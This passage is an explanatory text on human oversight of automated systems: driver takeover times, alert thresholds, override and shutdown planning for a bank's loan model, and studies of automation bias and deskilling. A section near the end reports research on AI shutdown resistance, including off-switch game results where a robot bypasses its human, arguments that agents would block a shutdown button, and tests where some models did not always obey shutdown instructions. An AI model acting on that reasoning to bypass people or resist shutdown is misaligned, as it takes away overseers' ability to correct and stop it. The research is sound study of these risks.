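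The condition should use times from slow cases. An average of 11.5 hours would give little assurance if one intervention in ten took 30 hours. Understanding is probably the hardest step to estimate, because it depends on how unfamiliar the fault is and whether officers have kept up their skills.

### How quickly drivers take over

The best measurements of these steps come from cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself and requests a takeover when it reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. In one collection of 520 cases it cites, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies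 ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed around the average would leave many people too little time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier results in which takeovers without time pressure took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, links faster takeovers to urgent situations, having already taken over in the same experiment, and requests that use sound or vibration. Drivers who held a device or looked at something other than the road took longer. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

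Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, as in the example. Some of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found this too short for drivers to grasp the situation, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The average recommendation was 8.65 seconds, with 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds as a buffer. By that standard, the car in the example would make its request more than a second and a half too late.

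Giving drivers more time to take over is not always better, because they may see no reason for a very early request, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a suitable buffer. This is sensible but depends on a reliable prediction, and researchers have not yet established how large the buffer should be for different drivers and situations.

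Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them leave their lane. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving it, and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly any driver could respond that quickly, so in practice the driver has to watch the road and notice the problem without help.

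Most of this research comes from driving simulators, where takeover times can differ substantially from those in real cars. Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Drivers often took over without a request from the system. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

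The danger often grew after the driver had taken over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speed. In 78.5% of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A measurement that ends with the driver's first input therefore underestimates the time an intervention needs. The data do not prove that the drivers made things worse, since the gap was already closing and brakes need time to work.

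Likewise, if the bank times only how quickly supervisors click "hold", it leaves out the delay before the mailing program responds, during which a letter can still go out.

### What overseers need to see

A supervisor cannot read every decision. The bank's 1,000 weekly applications lead to about 50 automatic rejections each working day, and at 20 minutes a file, reading them would take almost 17 hours. The supervisor needs information that helps them choose which files to read.

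Monitoring a system depends on logs. For each application, the bank should record the data entered, the model version, the score, the cut-offs in force, the action taken and any intervention by staff. With these records, a supervisor who finds one salary of €320 can search for every other file that went through the same conversion. The draft European standard on logging, CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18229-1 (2026), has one heading for events that help a deployer monitor operation and another for continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment matters because a log designed for known faults may not capture a new kind.

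Confidence values indicate how certain a model's estimate is. Two applicants may both have an estimated 70% chance of repaying, one based on data from thousands of similar borrowers and the other based on data from six. An officer should look at the second application first. The bank can check the estimates against results. Of 100 borrowers with an estimated 70% chance, about 70 should repay. Even a model that passes this check can give a wrong estimate with high confidence for an unusual applicant, so the supervisor also needs a warning when an application differs greatly from the training data.

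Drift measures show whether applications or decisions are changing over time. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share in an earlier period. For each band, the difference between the new and old shares is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and the index is the sum of the results. Suppose the bank applies it to decisions, and approvals fall from 60% to 50%, rejections rise from 25% to 35%, and referrals stay at 15%. The index is then about 0.05. Lenders commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable, so this change would not trigger a warning, even though the system was rejecting 100 more people in every 1,000. The bank should therefore also track simple rates for each group.

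Drift does not prove that decisions are wrong, because applicants may have become less able to repay. The best evidence is whether borrowers repay, but the bank learns this only months or years later, and never for people it rejected.

### Where to set an alert threshold

An alert goes off when a measured value crosses a threshold. A sensitive threshold catches more errors but creates more work. Suppose 20 of the week's 250 automatic rejections are wrong, as in the earlier example, and a program ranks all 250 by how doubtful they look. The figures in the table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

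| Threshold | Files flagged | Wrong rejections caught | Wrong rejections missed | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3.3 hours |
| Medium | 40 | 12 | 8 | 13.3 hours |
| Low | 100 | 16 | 4 | 33.3 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches seven more errors and takes ten more hours of work, or about an hour and a half per error. Lowering it from medium to low takes five hours for each additional error caught. A bank that thinks sparing someone a wrongful rejection is worth five hours of an officer's time would choose the low threshold.

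The bank also needs enough staff to review the flagged files. The low threshold flags 20 files a day. If one officer has four hours a day for them, she can read 12, and the other eight letters go out unread after 24 hours. The bank then loses part of the benefit of a sensitive alert. If the officer takes the files in order of arrival, the most doubtful ones may be among those eight.

The bank can fill in such a table only if it knows how many errors the program misses, but nobody checks unflagged files for errors. An officer should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged rejections. If she reads 25 a week and keeps finding errors, the threshold is too high or the program is checking for the wrong signs.

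Alerts about groups involve a similar choice. Imagine that the 1,000 weekly applicants fall into 50 occupations with 20 people each, and that the system normally rejects a quarter of every group. In about 4% of weeks, a given group will have nine or more rejections by chance alone. An alert set at nine would produce about two false alarms a week across the 50 groups, while an alert set at ten would produce fewer than one. Now suppose a fault doubles the nurses' risk of rejection to one half. The alert at nine would have a 75% chance of catching it within the first week, and the alert at ten a 59% chance.

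Two false alarms a week seem acceptable for catching a fault that could affect hundreds of nurses. But the group alert needs a week of data, and by then most of the letters have gone out. It can protect later applicants, but it helps those from the first week only if someone reopens their files.

### When nobody can react in time

When the timing condition fails, the simplest remedy is to delay the harm, as the bank does by holding its letters. But a car cannot pause in front of the roadworks, and a card payment has to clear within a second. In such cases, organisations can use four other kinds of measure, alone or together.

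**Narrower use.** The organisation keeps the system out of situations where people would have to react too fast. A manufacturer could restrict automated driving to low speeds, where the same warning distance gives the driver more time. The bank could exempt self-employed applicants from automatic rejection if its model has little data on them.

**Automatic safeguards.** A second mechanism acts when a person does not. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, as the industry site MarkLines reproduces them, require the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must also switch off films and other distractions on its built-in screens as soon as it makes the request, which should shorten the first step of a takeover. For the bank, a program could suspend automatic rejections if their number suddenly doubled. Such safeguards are fast, but they can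 fail or go off without cause, and stopping can be dangerous, for instance in the middle lane of a motorway.

**Prior limits.** People make the important decisions before the system starts. For card payments, the bank could let its fraud detection block single transactions but never a whole account. The system would still make mistakes within a second, but no single mistake could leave a customer without any money. Rules for driverless cars also rely on advance checks. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must test each system in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and document why it can drive safely without a person.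 A related UN regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending. The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026).

In **later review**, people examine decisions after they have taken effect, correct what they can and change the system. The proposed global rules require monitoring and reporting throughout a vehicle's life. At the bank, an officer could unblock a legitimate card payment the next morning and have the fraud rule adjusted. That helps a customer whose online order arrives a day late but does little for one who was stranded at a petrol station at night. If such cases were common, the bank would have to narrow what the system may block.

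## Overriding, reversing and stopping a system

A person can disregard an AI system's output, override it before it takes effect, reverse an action the system has already taken (for example, by unblocking a card payment the next morning), or bring the whole system to a safe state. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make all four possible, but each needs its own technical preparation, so a system that supports one may lack another.

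| Intervention | What the person does | What the system needs | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides without using the output | A way to finish the task without the output, and no program that acts on it first | An officer decides a referred application from the payslips and ignores the score |
| Override | Replaces the output with a decision of their own | An entry that takes priority over the output in every connected program | An officer changes a rejection to an approval before the letter goes out |
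| Reverse | Undoes an action already taken | A record of the action and of the earlier state, and a counter-action for each effect | An officer reopens a rejected application and makes an offer |
| Safe state | Stops or restricts the system | A control that works even if the model fails, and a state that does no harm while it lasts | The supervisor's switch sends every new application to the officers |

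Connected programs can undermine an override. Suppose a pricing program also uses the loan score to set the interest rate. An officer who approves an application despite a low score has overridden the decision, but the applicant may still get an expensive loan. If the software recalculates all open applications overnight, it could also turn the officer's approval back into a rejection unless it treats her entry as final.

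To reverse a loan rejection, a bank has to correct every record it has passed on, for example to a credit agency. But it cannot undo what the applicant did in the meantime. If she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, that contract still binds her, and the bank can at best pay her the difference.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A robot vacuum cleaner is safe as soon as someone switches it off, but according to the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a moving driverless car might have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. At 108 km/h, braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres. The car still has to steer and detect obstacles during that time, so cutting the power to its computer would be a dangerous way to stop it. If the car hits someone, no later command can reverse the injury.

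A badly timed stop can also do harm at the bank. Suppose a supervisor suspects that the system has approved the wrong people and halts all payments. A customer who relied on her approved loan when she signed the contract for a house could miss the payment date. It would be safer to stop new decisions while the bank pays out the loans it has already approved.

Some faults don't require a stop. For a brief failure with a manageable risk, Fraunhofer recommends fault tolerance, which means keeping basic functions running until someone has fixed the fault. A car that briefly cannot reliably locate an object can keep driving if the last known distance was large for its speed, but otherwise it should brake. The bank could also queue applications during a ten-minute outage of its document reader, and pass them to staff if the outage lasts longer.

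If a system has a high need for protection in the catalogue's dimension of safety and security, it must have a stop function that:

- takes priority over all other functions;
- ends all threats from the parts under the system's control;
- lets people control threats that the system causes;
- stays active until someone resets it;
- resets only after explicit confirmation.

The loan system poses little physical danger and may not reach this rating, but the rules on resetting would be useful for it too. Without them, an overnight server restart could switch the automatic rejections back on while the supervisor believed they were off.

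### Planning a shutdown

Fraunhofer requires the organisation to identify in advance the situations in which it would have to shut the system down, completely or in part, so that nobody has to work out the details during an emergency. These situations include injuries, property damage and violations of personal rights, such as discrimination that the organisation cannot fix immediately. For each situation, a shutdown plan gives the reasons for the shutdown and its priority, which people or roles carry it out and how, how to compensate for the outage, and the expected effects. The plan covers short-term, medium-term and permanent shutdowns.

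At the bank, the supervisor on duty might be allowed to stop automatic rejections immediately, without approval. The head of the risk department could order a full shutdown, and the board a permanent one. Staff would work overtime to cover a shutdown of a few days, while a longer one would require staff from other departments. Fraunhofer also wants users and affected people to know how a shutdown can come about and who decides on it.

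The plan has to compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 12 nurses on temporary contracts every week. The bank receives 1,000 applications a week, each takes an officer 20 minutes, and the officers can work at most a combined 110 hours a week, including overtime. Of the applications the system would decide alone, 60 come from people on temporary contracts.

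| Response | Work for officers per week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50 hours | 12 nurses wrongly rejected every week |
| Send applicants on temporary contracts to officers | 70 hours | Those 60 people wait longer, but an officer considers each case |
| Stop all automatic rejections | 133 hours | The backlog grows by 70 applications a week |
| Stop all automatic decisions | 333 hours | The backlog grows by 670 applications a week |

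The partial shutdown for temporary contracts is clearly the best choice if the bank knows that the fault affects only those cases. If it knows only that some rejections are wrong, it would do better to stop all rejections and accept a small backlog. A full shutdown would make sense if the system were mixing up applicants' files, because the approvals would be unreliable too.

A partial shutdown is possible only if the developers built the software so that staff can switch off individual functions. Fraunhofer requires documentation of these options and a check of the other programs and business processes that depend on each function. For example, if a scoring function is switched off, a pricing program that uses its scores might treat the missing value as zero and charge everyone the highest rate.

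The catalogue contains no formula for weighing the two kinds of harm. A week's delay for 670 people and a wrongful rejection for 12 have no common unit, and if the rejections are discriminatory, the bank can hardly justify them by pointing to its overtime costs. Comparing the harms is still useful because the bank then has to look for a response between carrying on and switching everything off.

### When a bank cannot afford to stop

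The figures in the table depend on how many officers the bank still employs. If the system works well for five years, the bank may let half of them go, leaving 55 hours of officer time a week. A full shutdown would then add 835 applications to the backlog every week. Even the partial shutdown for temporary contracts would need 15 hours more than the officers have. The switch would still work, but the fault that harmed the 12 nurses would be much harder to stop because too few officers would be left to take over the system's work.

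Fraunhofer warns that this kind of dependence can make a shutdown effectively impossible, which would defeat the purpose of human supervision. It calls for precautions against this. The most reliable precaution is to keep enough trained officers, but the bank then gives up part of the savings it bought the system to get. An earlier version of the model could take over within minutes, but it may have the same fault. A simple fixed rule could decide the clearest cases, but the bank would have to test it beforehand, and its decisions would also be automated. The bank could also temporarily stop accepting applications, which protects applicants from wrong decisions but sends them to other lenders.

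Regularly switching the system off would show how dependent the bank has become on it. Suppose the bank does this for one day every three months, when it has its original 110 hours of officers' time a week, or 22 hours a day. The officers could decide 66 of the day's 200 applications. If they kept working overtime after the system was back on, they would need almost four more working days to clear the other 134. If they took three weeks instead, the bank would know that its shutdown plan no longer worked.

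### Will a goal-seeking system let people stop it?

The loan model cannot resist a shutdown, because it only turns applications into scores and has no access to the supervisor's switch. The problem of resistance arises with systems that choose actions based on predicted results. A robot whose goal is to bring coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chances of success, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

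*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the robot moves first. It can carry out an action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human but, unlike the human, it is uncertain what that is.

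Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, the average values are:

- **acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **switching off:** 0
- **deferring:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a human is the robot's best option because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. The advantage comes from the information in the human's choice, so deferring would not be better if the switch operated at random.

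Now suppose the human errs at rate e, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to them is worth 5. At 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

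The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability p, where p is above one half and the stakes are the same, deferring beats acting only while the human's error rate e is below 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it simply acted. A robot that is 95% sure should therefore defer only to someone who errs in fewer than 5% of cases.

This makes an overconfident robot dangerous. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.95. It would bypass a human who errs 10% of the time, although deferring would be worth 5 and acting only 2. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

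### Objections to the off-switch game

The most important assumption is that the robot already pursues the human's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. A robot whose only goal was coffee would gain nothing from the human's judgement. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a robot might not value learning, or might value it but be uncertain whether it would learn what people really prefer.

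The original model describes the robot's beliefs with a bell curve and assumes that people err less often when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider these choices often unnatural. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, they derive a version for any beliefs and error rates, which includes the calculation with e as a simple case. The original model also assumes that nothing is lost by asking. In the example with a faultless human, deferring gains 4 more than acting, so if the delay from each question lost more than 4, the robot would do better not to ask.

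Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI assistant helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion program suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

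| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old system, where the average result is −1, and agree on the new one, where it is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

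In this example, the assistant could tell the person which program it has. She would then allow only the two matching combinations, which would raise the average to 2 and leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues also show that partial measures, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make the assistant defer less. The bank's officers face a similar problem whenever the score depends on patterns they cannot see.

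The game also has only one round, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources available, a robot might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

Arguments that systems will resist being stopped have gaps too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about having ignored it. The objection is reasonable, but it again relies on the agent having suitable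 goals.

Thorstad also criticises some remedies for making agents perform worse. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between short and long runs, so that they have no reason to avoid a shutdown. In a simple game where a longer run lets an agent collect more coins, an agent trained this way often chooses the short run and collects fewer. This may be acceptable for a dangerous system, but it is a loss when the extra time would have been useful.

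### Learning from interruptions

Even if a system does nothing to prevent a stop, repeated stops can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

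Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong pursue this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. During the interruption, the robot follows different instructions, such as "stop moving", and the learning method should not count those forced actions as part of the task.

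Whether a robot is safely interruptible depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best next action. It uses the best next action even if an interruption forced the robot to do something else, so it is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot actually took, so it learns from forced actions too. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

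Their proofs require the stop button to fail sometimes, especially early on, because if interruptions always succeeded in certain situations, the robot might never explore enough to learn the task. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that a press works is at most 1 − 1/ln(t) after t steps, which is about 86% after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. No factory would accept such an unreliable emergency stop on a heavy robot. An operator could train the robot in a simulation first, but the guarantee would then not cover anything it went on learning at work.

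Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has chosen the right rewards. They leave open whether all learning methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and how a system should handle a shutdown announced in advance. A robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night should put down its load beforehand, so it must take the interruption into account after all.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven recent models to shut down during a task. The models obeyed most of these instructions, but none complied in every scenario. An emergency stop should therefore not depend on the system's cooperation. At the bank, the supervisor's switch should block the mailing and payment programs directly, and the AI system should have no permission to change the switch.

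## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

An override button helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if a loan officer notices that the score is wrong. Automation bias can lead officers to accept wrong outputs, which researchers call over-reliance, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject correct ones, which researchers call under-reliance.

A bank has to count both the system errors its officers miss and the sound decisions they overturn. Suppose the system gets 10 of 100 files wrong. An officer who accepts every output leaves 10 errors. A colleague who corrects six of them but also overturns 12 sound decisions leaves 16. She catches more of the system's errors, but her changes make the results worse overall. The bank can't tell this from her 82% rate of agreement with the system, because an officer who corrected nine errors and overturned nine sound decisions would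 have the same rate and leave only 10 errors.

### Why people trust a system too much or too little

Checking takes time, so people with a heavy workload are more likely to accept a system's output without checking it. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, instructs its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) consider this a plausible reason why the gender balance of the candidates the recruiters contacted varied from month to month.

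Rare errors are harder to find than frequent ones. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and one score in five is wrong, an officer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, she finds one about every 33 hours, and most of that time seems wasted. Staying attentive under these conditions is hard, even for someone who knows about automation bias.

Past accuracy also builds trust. After 200 correct scores, an officer has good reason to trust the next one, but those scores are weak evidence that the model will be right about a type of applicant that is new to it. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters worked with AI of different quality. With the better AI, experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones, and they benefited more from the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

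Accountability can make people more likely to accept an automated system's output or more likely to reject it, depending on which mistakes their employer notices. People who fear blame for overriding the system find it safer to agree with it. But a loan officer whom the bank blames for every default among the loans she signs may distrust a high score that is correct.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

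The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) studied these failures among professionals who make lending or hiring decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, covers 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources.

The researchers first needed applicants whose later performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 people from the general population in the two countries completed two tasks. In the first, which stood for job performance, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. In the second, they received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and they decided how much to pay back. On average they solved 61 sums and returned 108 units.

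The team used these results to train a "generic" and a "fair" AI for each sector. The generic AI used the applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality, which reduced its accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 participants worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a financial reason to use good advice.

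Participants made little use of the AI's ratings. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants whom participants chose with those whom the AI recommended:

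| Average result | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the chosen borrower | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Units repaid by the recommended borrower | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Sums solved by the chosen job applicant | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums solved by the recommended job applicant | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Participants with AI did no better than those without it, who did no better than someone choosing at random. Following the AI every time would have paid more. That advantage may be smaller in reality, because the team had too little data to set some aside for testing its models. The professionals also had only six facts about each applicant, which left them little room to use their experience.

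### How the advice changed discrimination

Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italian applicants. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had not discriminated by nationality when they decided alone. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians.

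The 2025 report is inconsistent about how the generic AI affected gender discrimination. One chapter reports only less discrimination against men, while the summary, like the conference paper, describes a new bias against women. In both accounts, the generic AI moved choices away from women.

Advice that participants seldom followed could still change the outcome, because a small influence on many decisions adds up. For example, if the woman wins 525 of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and the AI changes just 50 of these choices in the man's favour, the man wins 525 instead. Gaudeul and colleagues found that a better grade made an applicant more likely to be successful, even after they had accounted for the applicant's characteristics.

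The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. The paper supports the second statement. The first is right that adherence was low, but "ignored" is too strong because the advice measurably shifted decisions.

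Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred men, for example, chose more men, but participants' preferences had about the same influence with either AI as without one. So neither AI restrained people's preferences or helped them discriminate more precisely.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants lost money by overriding useful advice, which fits that conclusion. The generic AI's effect on women and Italians fits it less well, because there participants absorbed some of the system's errors. A loan officer could likewise distrust the score in general and still let it influence her against certain applicants.

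Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who did not. A bank therefore learns little by asking its officers how much they depend on the score.

### What the professionals said

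The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each and held workshops with some of them. The volunteers distinguished between their own biases, their employer's and society's. They saw their role as representing the employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. One said staff could depart from an AI's credit recommendation if they had a good justification, such as a conversation with the customer.

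Most were happy to let AI analyse data but wanted less of it in important decisions. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, especially when assessing qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent 1,411 professionals, but their complaint about missing feedback helps explain the experiment's result. Participants saw no results between their choices, so they could not discover that the AI was choosing better than they were. The volunteers' loyalty to the employer is also relevant to the bank. If its guidelines reward a low default rate and do not mention discrimination, its officers may never object to a score that disadvantages nurses on temporary contracts.

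### Recruiters who search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in practice at Jobindex, the job portal where Kaya works. Its recruiters contact people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs about open positions. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. They can look through this list or skip it, and can search the database themselves either way.

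The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It measures gender balance by dividing the success rate of women in the database by that of men. A value of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 means women's rate was 80% of men's.

| How the list of candidates came about | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters search alone | 0.813 |
| AI's top recommendations, with no human selection | 0.699 |
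| Recruiters check the recommendations, then search | 0.854 |

The combination produced the most balanced lists. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list, well above the AI's own 0.699, and 0.876 among those they found afterwards by searching. The ratio also rose with the attention recruiters gave candidates. In the combined process, it was 0.734 for the CVs they saw in a list, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted.

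The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may not be an effect of the AI, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. They may have used the AI more for jobs where a balanced list was easier to put together. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the recruiters contacted the best-qualified people.

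Two differences from the JRC's experiment may explain why oversight seems to have worked better in Denmark. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, while the JRC's participants saw each applicant's gender and nationality. Jobindex's recruiters could also add candidates of their own, while the JRC's participants could only choose one of two. The bank could remove names and photos from the files its officers read, but adding candidates would be harder because a bank can decide only on the people who apply.

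### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results do not depend on one workplace. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together.

The researchers compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results typically vary. Suppose officers judge 80 of 100 files correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 files. If the automated score helps them reach 85, g is about 0.5, conventionally called a medium effect.

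On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that this shortfall was no longer apparent in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken by themselves. It might therefore have been fading.

A later synthesis suggests that it was not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

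| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, two largely separate collections of studies, on different kinds of AI, found effects in the same direction.

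If a bank compared officers who see the score with officers who do not, it would probably find that those who see it decide better, and mistake this for evidence that its oversight works. To find out whether the officers decide worse than the system alone, it would also have to compare their decisions with the system's.

Oversight may still be useful despite these averages. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways it can be effective, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either the person or the system could alone. The meta-analyses test the third. An officer who adds nothing on an ordinary day may still prevent a disaster when a file conversion drops a digit from every salary, and an average over ordinary cases would not show this benefit.

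### What happens to skill

Overseers also need to remain able to judge a case without the system. In a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma rose by 8.1 percentage points when they used such systems. However, a study of colonoscopy suggests that the ability to judge cases without the system can decline quickly.

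*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines how often the same doctors found adenomas without AI before and after they began using it. Four Polish centres introduced the system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. The study compares 795 examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

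Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. If the AI caused the decline, their experience did not prevent it.

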